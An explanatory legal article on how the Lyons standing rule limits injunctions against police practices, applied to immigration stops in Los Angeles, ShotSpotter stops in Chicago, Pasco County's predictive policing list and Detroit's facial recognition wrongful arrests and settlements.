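# City of Los Angeles v. Lyons and Court Orders Against AI Policing Tools

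## What City of Los Angeles v. Lyons decided, and how it is read now

In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the US Supreme Court limited who may ask a federal court to stop a police practice. Los Angeles police had choked a motorist, Adolph Lyons, until he lost consciousness. The Court held that Lyons could sue the city for money but could not seek an order against future chokeholds, because he had not shown that the police were likely to choke him again. Civil rights lawyers now face the same test when they ask federal judges to restrict facial recognition, gunshot detection, predictive policing or license plate readers.

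A person suing in federal court must have standing, which means a personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Courts draw this requirement from Article III of the US Constitution. A person whom an officer injured last year has standing to seek damages, which are money for past harm. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and lawyers call it prospective relief because it governs future conduct. Under the Lyons rule, the past injury alone does not give the person standing to seek an injunction. The person must face a real and immediate threat of suffering the same injury again.

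### The traffic stop and the lawsuit

At about two in the morning on October 6, 1976, two officers pulled over Lyons, a 24-year-old Black man, for a burned-out tail-light. The account in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) comes from Lyons's evidence, which the city never tried to rebut. The officers met him with drawn revolvers and had him face the car with his hands on his head. When he dropped his hands after the pat-down, one officer slammed them back onto his head, and Lyons complained that the keys he was holding hurt him. Within ten seconds the officer put a forearm across his throat. Lyons regained consciousness face down on the ground, spitting blood and dirt, with a damaged larynx. The officers wrote him a traffic citation and let him go.

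Lyons sued four officers and the city in February 1977 under Section 1983, the federal civil rights statute. A city is liable under that statute only if the plaintiff proves an official policy or a settled custom. To meet that requirement, Lyons alleged that the city authorized its officers to choke people who did not threaten deadly force. One count of his complaint asked for an injunction limiting chokeholds to people who reasonably appeared to threaten deadly force.

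The trial judge first dismissed that count, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it. The trial court then found that the officers had used a department-authorized hold on Lyons without provocation, and it issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending trial) against chokeholds when nobody faced death or serious injury. Higher courts suspended the order, so it never took effect.

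In May 1982, while the case was pending in the Supreme Court and the deaths were a local controversy, the police chief banned one of the two holds in use. The city's police commission then imposed a six-month moratorium on the other, except where officers could use deadly force. Lyons now argued that he no longer needed an injunction, while the city argued that the dispute was not over because it could lift the moratorium at any time. The Court agreed with the city on that point, and then held by five votes to four that Lyons lacked standing to seek an injunction.

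### How the majority reasoned

Justice Byron White's majority opinion built on two earlier cases. In *O'Shea v. Littleton* (1974), a class of plaintiffs accused a county judge and a magistrate of discriminatory sentencing. The Court dismissed the suit because it assumed that the plaintiffs would obey valid laws and so would not come before those officials again. In *Rizzo v. Goode* (1976), Philadelphia residents complained of widespread police misconduct. They feared what a few unidentified officers might do, and they had not tied the incidents to any deliberate policy of the officials they had sued.

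White thought Lyons's claim failed without any extension of these cases. The choking in 1976 supported a claim for damages but did nothing to show that the police would choke him again. To show that, Lyons had to establish that he would have another encounter with the police, and also either that all Los Angeles officers always choke the people they encounter or that the city had ordered or authorized them to do so.

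Lyons seems to have already alleged the second alternative, and the trial court had found that the city authorized chokeholds when nobody faced death or grievous harm. White read the alternative more narrowly. Because Lyons had not resisted, the relevant policy would be one that let officers choke people who did not resist. The department's manual allowed the holds only on a suspect who was violently resisting or trying to escape. Lyons would therefore be choked again only if he unlawfully resisted or officers disobeyed their instructions. White dismissed both possibilities as speculation, and added that Lyons had reported no further trouble with the police in the five months before he sued.

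Lyons's fear of the police did not give him standing to seek an injunction, because standing depends on "the reality of the threat" and not on how a plaintiff feels about it. He also could not rely on the doctrine that a defendant cannot always escape an injunction by ceasing the challenged conduct. White wrote that a repetition of Lyons's injury was speculative even if the practice continued. A city can therefore defeat a request for an injunction even if it admits that the challenged practice will continue.

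White's second ground was that even if the damages suit gave Lyons standing to ask for an injunction, he would not qualify for one, because courts grant injunctions only against irreparable injury, meaning injury that money cannot compensate for. Without a real threat of another choking, there was no such injury to prevent, and damages could compensate him for the first. White also urged federal judges to show restraint when asked to direct state and local law enforcement. Lyons could still pursue his damages claim and litigate in that suit whether the officers and the city had broken the law.

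### The case for the rule, and Marshall's objection

One reason for the rule is the limit on judicial power. A person under no particular threat is in the same position as every other resident who dislikes what the police do, and White thought such grievances belonged with local authorities. He pointed to the moratorium, which followed a heated public debate, as an example. Another reason is federalism, because a federal injunction makes a federal judge supervise a local police force, with contempt as the penalty for disobedience. A third is that the rule leaves other checks on police conduct in place. Damages suits and criminal prosecutions remain available, and state courts may apply looser standing rules.

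Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, responded with evidence from the record. Between February 1975 and July 1980, Los Angeles officers applied chokeholds at least 975 times, about once every two days, in more than three-quarters of the altercations they reported. Sixteen people had died after chokeholds since 1975. Twelve of them were Black men, in a city where Black men were 9 percent of the population. Six of the sixteen died after the trial court issued its injunction, while higher courts kept it from taking effect.

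These figures support Marshall's main objection. Police were almost certain to use another chokehold on someone in Los Angeles, but the chance that it would be any given resident was remote. If standing requires each plaintiff to show that he personally will be injured, nobody can challenge the policy, however certain it is to injure someone. Marshall argued that under this rule, if a police department decided to shoot one suspect in ten, no federal court could forbid it, and judges could only award damages to the survivors. White replied that Marshall had never confronted the requirement of a personal threat, which identifies their disagreement but doesn't answer Marshall's example.

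Marshall also objected to splitting one dispute into two. To win damages from the city, Lyons had to prove that its chokehold policy was unconstitutional, and the injunction depended on the same question, so he clearly had a stake in the answer. Marshall argued that earlier cases had asked whether a plaintiff had a stake in the dispute and had left the choice of remedy for later. The plaintiffs in *O'Shea* and *Rizzo* had sought no damages from the officials in question, so they could rely only on the threat of future harm. Marshall's reading of the precedents is persuasive, but the majority rejected it, and courts now begin every case on the subject by considering standing separately for each remedy.

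### Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo

The most prominent recent use of *Lyons* also came from Los Angeles. In June 2025 federal immigration agents, many of them masked and armed, began raiding car washes, tow yards, bus stops and Home Depot parking lots. They made nearly 2,800 arrests in about a month. Several organizations and five people whom agents had stopped filed suit. On July 11 the trial court found ample evidence that agents were choosing whom to stop based solely on four factors: apparent race or ethnicity, speaking Spanish or accented English, the type of location, and the type of work. The Fourth Amendment requires officers to have reasonable suspicion about a particular person before detaining them, even briefly. The court held that the four factors, alone or together, do not create reasonable suspicion, and it temporarily barred stops based only on them.

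On September 8, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that order. The unsigned decision was four sentences long, as SCOTUSblog noted, and gave no reasons. Justice Kavanaugh (2025), in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, explained only his own vote. He thought the plaintiffs probably lacked standing because their theory "largely tracks" the one that failed in *Lyons*. Agents had stopped them before and they feared it would happen again, but he saw no good basis for expecting another unlawful stop, let alone an imminent one. He added that agents rely on many factors, so a future stop of the same people might be lawful. Alternatively, he thought the four factors together could amount to reasonable suspicion.

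Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replied that the facts were the reverse of those in *Lyons*, where the plaintiff would be choked again only after an improbable chain of events. Agents had seized these plaintiffs at work or on the way there, and the plaintiffs would be going back to work, which was enough to expose them to another seizure. Agents had visited one car wash four times in nine days. The trial court had found that the practice was officially approved and that there was a real and immediate threat it would continue, and the government had not shown those findings to be wrong.

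Sotomayor's argument is stronger. Kavanaugh's point about other factors would matter if the evidence showed agents using them, but the government chose not to dispute before the Ninth Circuit that the stops rested on the four factors alone. His opinion also does not discuss the repeated visits. The law professor Michael Dorf reached much the same view in *Working While Brown is the New Driving While Black* (2025). He wrote that Kavanaugh was entitled to rely on *Lyons*, as justices appointed by Democratic presidents had done, but applied it badly to people whose workplaces were targets.

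Two of the reasons behind *Lyons* were also weak or absent here. The defendants were federal officers, so a federal court would not have been intruding on a local police force. Kavanaugh noted that the plaintiffs had standing to seek damages, but the Supreme Court has narrowed damages suits against federal agents so much that few can succeed. Neither point helps a plaintiff who sues a city police department, because the federalism concern then applies in full and Section 1983 provides a damages claim.

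No other justice joined the concurrence, so it binds no court. Nobody outside the Court knows whether the majority acted on standing, on the Fourth Amendment or on the breadth of the order. The early effect on other judges was limited. In January 2026 the Tenth Circuit unanimously found standing in a challenge to roadside detentions by the Kansas Highway Patrol without mentioning *Vasquez Perdomo*, though it reversed the trial court on other grounds. Several courts, including the Tenth Circuit, have distinguished *Lyons* in cases where police stopped people who were acting lawfully.

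### Does a class action change the calculation?

Sharon Brett (2026) makes the fullest criticism of the concurrence in *Lyons, Remedies, and the Fourth Amendment in Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*. Brett teaches law at the University of Kansas and has litigated class actions over police misconduct. She first argues that Lyons sued only for himself, while the plaintiffs in *Vasquez Perdomo* sued on behalf of everyone the raids might reach. In a class action, she argues, the named plaintiff represents the risk to all the members as well as his own. Courts already let some class actions continue after the named plaintiff's own risk has disappeared, and they have allowed class suits over prisons and foster care without treating *Lyons* as an obstacle.

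The idea would answer Marshall's puzzle. Nobody can say which resident the police will choke next, but a class of all residents will almost certainly include that person. However, *O'Shea* is an obstacle to treating the idea as current law, because the Court dismissed that class suit on the ground that the threat to the plaintiffs was too speculative. White said that *Lyons* was "on all fours" with it. He also refused to let Lyons rely on the rules about when a live case expires, from which Brett draws her closest analogy. She acknowledges that the Supreme Court has not yet adopted the broader view.

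Yet *O'Shea* does not settle the Los Angeles case. In *O'Shea*, the Court relied on the assumption that the plaintiffs would stay out of court by obeying the law, but obeying the law does not protect someone whom agents seize at work. The two cases differ in the conduct that exposes people to harm, and they would differ in the same way if each plaintiff had sued alone.

Brett also writes, mistakenly, that the plaintiffs had not yet asked the trial court to certify the suit as a class action. According to Sotomayor's dissent, they had, and a hearing was set for September 24. The correction slightly strengthens Brett's criticism that Kavanaugh acted before the trial court could decide the matter. It is mostly relevant to who benefits from an injunction. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Court limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs themselves need for complete relief, but Kavanaugh wrote separately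 that courts may still grant preliminary relief to a whole class.

Her second argument is that the Court has been more lenient outside policing. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court let a rejected applicant challenge the University of Michigan's freshman admissions policy, although he had enrolled elsewhere and would never apply as a freshman again. The majority did not mention *Lyons*. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Court let a website designer challenge a Colorado anti-discrimination law before the state had enforced it against her. *303 Creative* is the weaker example, because the designer planned the conduct that the state might punish and, as Brett concedes, the parties barely contested standing. *Gratz* is much harder to reconcile with *Lyons*. It suggests that the Court applies the rule more strictly in police cases than the rule's wording requires, but a trial judge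 hearing a police case still has to apply *Lyons*.

### The rulings of 2026

The stay in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25A169* (2025) suspended only the order of July 11, 2025, pending appeal, so the case continued. The plaintiffs gathered evidence from the government, and in August 2026 the trial court refused to dismiss their complaint. In September it ordered agents to assess whether a person was likely to escape before making a warrantless immigration arrest. It also certified a class that includes people whom agents will arrest in the future. ACLU SoCal's *Federal Court Blocks Unlawful Warrantless Immigration Arrests in Southern California* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' side, quotes the court's finding that the policy was "ongoing" and not the work of "agents going rogue."

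An injunction against the stops themselves followed in October. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Order Granting in Part Stop/Arrest Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relied on recorded statements and sworn testimony from agents, one of whom described an approach of "See bodies, chase bodies." The judge found that the plaintiffs would probably prove a policy of stopping people because they look Latino, or Latino and working class. The judge also partly certified a class, according to *Federal Judge Grants Injunction Against DHS from Conducting Stops without Suspicion* (2026). Twenty-one cities and Los Angeles County had joined the request for the order, including the City of Los Angeles, the defendant that won *Lyons* in 1983.

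White had faulted Lyons for failing to show that the city authorized what its officers did to him. The October findings, if they hold, would show that authorization for the stops. They are preliminary, and the judge left the final decision on the policy for later. Orders of this kind are also vulnerable on appeal. Bennett and Barajas (2026) reported in September, in *For Central Valley farmworkers, a court order brought calm*, that a similar restriction on warrantless arrests elsewhere in California was on hold.

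## Gunshot alerts and predictive policing: showing that another stop is likely

The plaintiffs in *Vasquez Perdomo* expected agents to stop them again because they would keep working in the places that agents raided. Two Chicago men had already made a similar argument in *Williams v. City of Chicago*, which concerned ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection product. Gunshot detection uses microphones and software to classify sounds as gunfire and send police to the estimated location. In September 2023, a federal judge allowed the men to seek an injunction.

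### Two stops after ShotSpotter alerts

On April 19, 2021, Daniel Ortiz was outside a laundromat on Chicago's Northwest Side, finishing his family's laundry, when two officers answering an alert pulled into the parking lot. They handcuffed and frisked him, questioned him about gunfire and searched his car, where they found marijuana and a bottle of prescription drugs. He spent the night in jail, and a court dismissed the charges the next day.

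On July 18, 2022, officers responding to another alert went to an AutoZone in Englewood, on the South Side, where Derick Scruggs worked as an armed security guard. They searched him and held him as a shooting suspect until a supervisor told them to let him go. The next day they came back, detained him again and arrested him because his state registration card had lapsed. Prosecutors dropped that charge two months later.

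These accounts come from the plaintiffs' complaint, the MacArthur Justice Center's *Amended Civil Rights Class Action Complaint* (2022). It also alleges that ShotSpotter sent officers out about 100 times a day, and that they found no sign of a gun-related incident more than 90 percent of the time. The judge's summary of the complaint describes 90 percent of the alerts as false alarms, which is a stronger claim because a shooter may leave nothing behind for officers to find. According to the complaint, the city's inspector general found that officers had detained more than 2,400 people over 18 months, either after an alert or because an area had a history of alerts.

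The plaintiffs wanted an order ending the city's use of ShotSpotter and barring officers from using its alerts to justify investigatory stops. The city asked the judge to dismiss that request under *Lyons*. It argued that two separate past incidents did not establish a continuing violation and that nothing in the men's personal circumstances put them at substantial risk of another stop.

### Why the judge let the men seek an injunction

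In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), Judge Lindsay Jenkins rejected the city's argument. The ruling relied on *Smith v. City of Chicago*, a 2015 stop-and-frisk decision by the same court. The *Smith* plaintiffs said police had stopped them while they were walking home from the grocery store, standing outside their homes or taking photographs. The court distinguished *Lyons* because the plaintiffs had been doing nothing unlawful. Jenkins thought the same was true of Ortiz and Scruggs, who would go on living, working and traveling where alerts were frequent.

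Jenkins described *Lyons* as a case about a stop prompted by the plaintiff's own unlawful conduct, which the Supreme Court assumed he would not repeat. This is a loose reading, since White's argument was about resisting the officers, not the burned-out tail-light. The distinction is more convincing when it rests on resistance, because people can protect themselves from a policy aimed at those who resist by not resisting, but can protect themselves from a policy of stopping whoever is near an alert only by staying out of the neighborhood.

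The argument therefore depends on such a policy existing, and the city pointed out that the *Smith* plaintiffs had alleged one. Jenkins agreed, but found that the plaintiffs had alleged the same in this complaint: that the city encouraged officers to treat people near an alert as suspects and to stop them on that basis, contrary to the city's own rule requiring reasonable suspicion. Without that allegation, the next unlawful stop would depend on officers disobeying their instructions, a possibility White had dismissed as speculation.

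The case was weakest on whether each man was himself likely to be stopped again. Ortiz alleged only that he regularly went about his business in parts of the city that the sensors covered. Jenkins relied on Scruggs living in South Shore and working in Englewood, where alerts were especially common. But the complaint also says that Scruggs lost his livelihood because of the arrest and still could not work as a guard.

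The complaint's figures also suggest a low average risk. The inspector general's count comes to about 1,600 detentions a year, and the sensors covered 12 of the city's 22 police districts. Even if only a million people lived in those districts, the average resident's chance of being detained this way in a given year would have been less than two in a thousand. Some people presumably faced a much higher risk than others, but the plaintiffs would have needed evidence of how much higher their own risk was.

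The plaintiffs did not have to prove their allegations yet. The city moved to dismiss the complaint before the parties had tested any evidence, so Jenkins had to accept the factual allegations as true and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiffs' favor. The ruling establishes that allegations like these can survive a motion to dismiss, but Jenkins did not find that the policy existed or that either man was likely to be stopped again.

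### The lawful-conduct distinction after 2025

Kavanaugh's concurrence in *Vasquez Perdomo* would make the Chicago argument harder to win, because he applied *Lyons* to people who were also behaving lawfully when agents stopped them.

Lawyers for the individual officers in Chicago made an argument similar to Kavanaugh's point that a future stop might be lawful. They suggested that Ortiz's "evasive behavior" or other observations might have justified his stop. Jenkins called the argument half-hearted, because Ortiz had alleged that the alert was the only reason for the stop. The officers were trying to defeat his claim over the 2021 stop, but under Kavanaugh's approach a city could use the same argument against standing. It could say that officers answering the next alert may well have an additional, lawful reason to stop the plaintiff.

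Most trial courts will probably keep drawing the distinction for now, since the concurrence isn't binding and appeals courts still draw it. But Ortiz and Scruggs had less evidence of repetition than the Los Angeles plaintiffs, whose workplace had been raided repeatedly. Each Chicago man described one alert that led to a stop, and Scruggs's second detention was a continuation of the first. A plaintiff bringing such a case today would be wise to collect records of alerts and stops around his home and workplace.

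### Lucy Parsons Labs and the cost of opposing a tool

One plaintiff, the Chicago nonprofit Lucy Parsons Labs, did not have to show that a future stop was likely. The group, which investigates police surveillance, claimed organizational standing, meaning that it had itself suffered an injury. It said it had spent time and money on ShotSpotter trainings, public records requests and a local coalition against the system, and that this work had taken resources from its projects on facial recognition and civil asset forfeiture and set back its fundraising.

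The city replied that a group which exists to oppose police surveillance is not injured by doing that work. Jenkins disagreed, following *Common Cause Indiana v. Lawson*, a 2019 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The Seventh Circuit held that a voting rights group had standing because it diverted resources to counteract a change in voter registration law, even though it existed to do that kind of work. The great advantage of this theory for opponents of police technology was that it avoided *Lyons*, because a group's spending continues for as long as the police use the tool and nobody has to show whom they will stop next.

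The Supreme Court undercut this theory nine months later in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion had challenged federal decisions that made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations said they had been forced to pay for studies, petitions and public education, which drew resources from their other work. Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, held that an organization cannot give itself standing by spending money to investigate and oppose a policy. He narrowly read the precedent behind the theory, *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). In *Havens*, a landlord's lies about vacant apartments had directly interfered with a counseling service that the plaintiff group already ran for people looking for housing.

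Most of what Lucy Parsons Labs described resembles the spending that the Court rejected. A similar group would now have to show that the police tool directly impairs a service the group provides, which is hard for an organization that mainly does research and advocacy. The group could still sue on behalf of its members. Lucy Parsons Labs had alleged that its members lived in or traveled through the covered districts, but Jenkins did not need to decide whether that was enough. This kind of standing requires at least one member who could have sued alone, so a group seeking an injunction against police stops still has to satisfy *Lyons*.

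### How the Chicago case ended

Mayor Brandon Johnson ended the ShotSpotter contract, and the city turned the microphones off in September 2024. This political decision gave the plaintiffs the main thing they wanted from an injunction, but a later mayor could reverse it. WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reported in March 2026 that the City Council had twice demanded that Johnson restore the system. The city's 2026 budget also included $5 million that could pay for a new gunshot detection contract. Johnson said he would not sign one until officials found something that works.

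The lead plaintiff, Michael Williams, had spent 11 months in jail on a murder charge after a passenger in his car was shot dead. According to the complaint, officers relied on ShotSpotter to claim that the shot came from inside the car. SoundThinking (2026), the company behind the system, denies that its alert led to the arrest, which came nearly three months later, after a police investigation. In 2026 Williams accepted the city's offer of a $500,000 judgment, a procedure that lets a defendant end a case before trial. The judgment contained no finding that the city was responsible. The previous August, the city had agreed to pay $90,000 to two men who said that officers had improperly stopped them because of alerts. WTTW News, which did not name the men, described their case as a separate lawsuit. Its report on the two payments mentions no court order limiting what officers may do after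 an alert.

Williams suffered by far the worst injury of the three men, and it was worth the most in damages. But it would have been the weakest basis for an injunction, because he was extremely unlikely to face a second murder charge over another misused alert.

### Pasco County's list of "prolific offenders"

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it, and to direct police accordingly. From 2013 to 2022 the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, applied it to individuals, keeping a list of "prolific offenders" and sending deputies to their homes. Four residents, represented by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, sued Sheriff Chris Nocco in March 2021 in *Taylor v. Nocco*. Dalanea Taylor had been on the list, and Tammy Heilman, Darlene Deegan and Robert Jones each had a son on it.

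The Pasco County program used only modest automation. The Pasco County Sheriff's Office's *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023) acknowledges that the initial list used "objective scoring." A public records petition by the Southern Poverty Law Center describes a score that counted three years of arrests and suspected offenses. Analysts then edited the results, according to the Institute for Justice's *Innocent Until Predicted Guilty* (2021). The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted*, the investigation that exposed the program, described some of the analysts' decisions as arbitrary.

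The Pasco Sheriff's Office described its method differently to different audiences. In a letter, it told people on the list that an "unbiased, evidence-based risk assessment" had selected them, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Pasco Sheriff's Office letter targets residents for 'increased accountability'* (2021). When residents sued, the office denied that this was predictive policing and said it went by criminal history, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Sheriff Accused of Violating Civil Rights through Intel Program* (2021). The evidence suggests that the office used a simple points formula that analysts could adjust. The court never had to decide how well the formula predicted crime, because the lawsuit was about what deputies did with the list.

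The Institute for Justice's *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) alleges that deputies came to Taylor's homes for more than three years after her release from prison at 17, sometimes every other day. They came to Heilman's for five years, at times more than once a day. They once used a bullhorn outside Deegan's house to order out a son who was not there. Jones sometimes returned from work to find as many as 18 deputies outside, banging on the windows while his young daughters hid under a bed. Deputies also cited the parents for things like long grass and missing house numbers. They arrested Jones five times in seven months without a conviction, and he moved his family out of the county but later returned.

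The sheriff disputed much of this. He said in his motion that in the vast majority of checks, deputies simply walked to the front door, knocked and talked to whoever answered. But he also referred to "the hundred or so" checks on the plaintiffs and their families.

### Why a list makes repetition easier to show

A ShotSpotter stop depends on a sound near the plaintiff and on officers choosing him from the people nearby. In Pasco County, the deputies started with a name and an address. According to the sheriff's motion, the written policy called for at least one check a month, though the motion later gives the figure as one a quarter. The complaint alleges that when the plaintiffs asked deputies to stop coming, the deputies replied that the program required the visits. For someone on the list, another visit was close to certain. Because the list named the people to be visited, the program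 avoids the difficulty Marshall identified in *Lyons*, where another chokehold was almost certain but its victim was unknown.

However, another visit is not necessarily another violation, because police may generally knock on a door and try to talk to the people inside, as any visitor may. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024) held that the sheriff's written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and left for trial whether deputies had a custom of carrying out the checks unconstitutionally. The sheriff stressed that the policies did not cover climbing fences or how deputies should behave. If only the worst visits were illegal, the plaintiffs would have had to show that those were likely to recur. Their better theory was that frequent visits without suspicion were themselves the violation, since the written schedule would then be evidence of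 future injury.

The sheriff cited *Lyons* to dispute the plaintiffs' standing to seek an injunction. His strongest point was that nobody in the case was still on the list. Jones's son had left it after 2016 and Taylor in September 2019. Deegan's son had died in December 2019, and the office removed Heilman's son in September 2020, six months before the lawsuit. The plaintiffs had not asked to represent a class, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, so they could not rely on the risk to people the office was still visiting.

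But the visits may have continued after people came off the list. According to the complaint, the last visit to Taylor was in September 2020, a year after the sheriff says her designation ended. Heilman swore that two deputies came to "check on" her son after January 2023, when the office adopted a replacement program. Jones swore that patrol vehicles had surrounded his house for no apparent reason. The sheriff dismissed such evidence as "occasional sightings of law enforcement."

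### What ending the program did to the claim

By then the sheriff also argued that there was nothing left for a court to forbid. Deputies made 229 checks in 2021, 75 of them in January, and only two in 2022. The office stopped producing the list in March 2022, saying that the work took too much of its analysts' time and that it needed to concentrate on fentanyl.

Courts call a claim moot when events after a lawsuit is filed leave nothing for a judge to remedy. To establish standing, plaintiffs must show that they faced a real threat when they sued, but a defendant who later drops the challenged practice must show that the practice cannot reasonably be expected to resume. The Supreme Court applied that test in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) and let a man's claim continue after the government had taken him off the no-fly list while his lawsuit was pending.

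Judge Steven Merryday applied *Fikre* in August 2024 and refused to throw out the request for an injunction. The sheriff had ended the program by executive decision, which he could easily reverse, and the replacement still allowed checks, though not random ones, on "focused offenders." These facts and the plaintiffs' sworn statements about later visits left a factual dispute over whether the program had really ended and whether it might return.

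The order is less helpful on standing. The sheriff argued that even if the program came back, it would not affect these four people. *Lyons* supports treating that as a separate question, because the Supreme Court found that case not moot and still denied standing. Merryday answered both arguments with the same evidence and did not discuss *Lyons*. A stricter judge could have accepted that the program might return and still asked each plaintiff why deputies would come to their door.

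The parties settled in December 2024, just before trial. In the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the sheriff stated that he had "absolutely and unambiguously discontinued" the designations and the repeated visits without suspicion, and promised not to return to a substantially similar process. The plaintiffs received $105,000. The agreement also states that some checks, including visits at night, went beyond what the Fourth Amendment allows an officer to do at an innocent person's door, and that checks interfered with the plaintiffs' family relationships and liberty.

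*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), the announcement from the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice, says that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution in three ways. The statements about the checks come close to that, but the settlement document also says that the sheriff "denies liability" and calls the deal a compromise of disputed claims. His office told a reporter that it would never apologize for keeping the community safe, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The promise matters more to the plaintiffs than the disputed admission because the federal court keeps the power to enforce the agreement. If the visits resume, the plaintiffs can return to the judge without having to prove standing under *Lyons* in a new lawsuit.

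## Facial recognition: showing that another false match is likely

The Pasco County deputies worked from a list of names, so it was clear whom they would visit next. With facial recognition, nobody knows in advance which innocent person the next search will return. The software compares a face in an image with stored photos and returns people who look similar. Each result is called a match, but it may be the wrong person.

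### Robert Williams's arrest and lawsuit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a Shinola store in 2018. They held him for thirty hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, describes the investigation in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose facial recognition search returned Williams's expired driver's license photo. Detroit police then showed a lineup including his photo to a security contractor who had not been at the store that day and knew of the theft only from the same video. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), she looked at a still from the video while she chose, and the detective in charge stood a few feet away. She picked Williams,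 and the detective requested a warrant.

Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false match. In April 2021 he sued the detective, the police chief and the city, seeking damages and an injunction. He alleged that the city had failed to train its officers in the technology's dangers.

The city seems never to have raised *Lyons*. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* shows that the city answered the complaint without moving to dismiss it, and the parties spent the next two years largely on disputes over evidence. Cunningham's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2023) lists 18 defenses for the city, including immunity, probable cause and the absence of any policy or custom behind the arrest, but it does not list standing.

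The omission did not settle the question, because parties cannot waive standing and a judge can raise it at any time. The city could have argued that new rules made a repetition unlikely, since its first directive on facial recognition took effect in September 2019, three weeks after a magistrate signed the warrant and four months before the arrest. But that argument would have defeated only the request for an injunction. The damages claim would have continued, with much of the same evidence about training and policy, which may be why the city's lawyers didn't raise the argument.

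### What Detroit agreed to

The parties settled in June 2024. The city agreed to pay $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and to change how its police use the technology. The terms are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024).

Detroit police may no longer arrest someone, or request a warrant, based on a facial recognition match and a lineup identification without additional, independent evidence. They also need a reason independent of the match to put a person in a lineup. This rule addresses the mistake in Williams's case, because a falsely matched person usually looks like the culprit, and a witness may well choose him because of that resemblance. Only eyewitnesses may now view a photo lineup, which would have excluded the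 contractor. The officer running the lineup must not know which photo shows the suspect.

The directive also limits searches to investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion, so detectives could not run one to investigate shoplifted watches. Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. The department had 180 days to audit past cases in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. It had to use a log that began in February 2017 and notify the prosecutor of any case that lacked independent evidence.

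The court can enforce the agreement until June 28, 2028. Until then the city may not weaken the new protections, and either side can ask the judge to act on a breach. After that, the department could ask the city's police commissioners to relax the rules.

These rules protect everyone in Detroit, although Williams might not have had standing to demand any of them. The city admitted no liability, and the order contains no ruling on standing. Williams's damages claim put a genuine dispute before the court, and the city could promise more in a settlement than a judge might have been able to order. As with the Pasco County settlement, Williams would not have to satisfy *Lyons* to enforce the promise.

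However, a plaintiff cannot force a defendant to settle on these terms. The same detective had also investigated a man named Oliver, whose wrongful arrest suit against Detroit ended two months later. *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (Kamani, 2026) reports a $110,000 payment and a dismissal. A city can offer money and refuse to discuss policy, and a plaintiff who has lost a job or a home may have good reason to accept.

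### What another wrongful arrest would require

If Detroit had refused to settle and had raised *Lyons*, Williams would have had to show it was likely that the police would run another search, that the software would wrongly return him again, and that officers would arrest him without adequate checking.

A department that uses the software will almost certainly run another search, and it is at least plausible that officers will not check the result adequately. Police departments have long warned officers not to treat a match as an identification, but the ACLU of Maryland says in a letter on facial recognition policy that in most of the known wrongful arrests, officers had received such a warning and made the arrest anyway. This evidence might help prove a custom of ignoring the written rule. A plaintiff would have the most difficulty showing that the software will falsely match the same person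 again.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that a database holds photos of 1,000,000 people and that police run 1,000 searches a year. One search in ten produces a wrong lead, and one wrong lead in ten ends in an arrest:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10 wrongful arrests a year

10 ÷ 1,000,000 = an average annual risk of 1 in 100,000 for each person

If the errors are independent, the chance of a year without any wrongful arrest is less than 1 in 20,000. But a person at average risk who stayed in the database for thirty years would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being arrested. These figures illustrate Marshall's objection to *Lyons*. A higher rate of careless arrests would not help a plaintiff much, because even if every wrong lead ended in an arrest, the average risk would be only 1 in 10,000 a year.

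The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counts 15 known victims of wrongful arrest after a false match in the United States, and there are surely others whose cases never became public. But even if the true total were a thousand times higher, an average resident's annual risk of such an arrest would be below 1 in 100,000.

### Why a person already mismatched may face a higher risk

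Williams could reply that his risk is higher than the average person's because the software has already picked his photo once and can do so again unless someone removes it. This would be most likely to happen if the watch thief remained free and another camera recorded him, since a new search could easily return the same lookalike. Detroit now requires lead reports, which include a warning that a result will always be false if the suspect has no photo in the database. Searches for a thief who isn't in the database could therefore lead police to the same innocent man several times.

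The arrest might increase the risk by adding a booking photo to the database, which gives the software a second image to match. Williams is also Black, and the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) notes that the technology is more likely to misidentify Black people. But detectives who know that the software has wrongly matched a man before have good reason to check before arresting him again.

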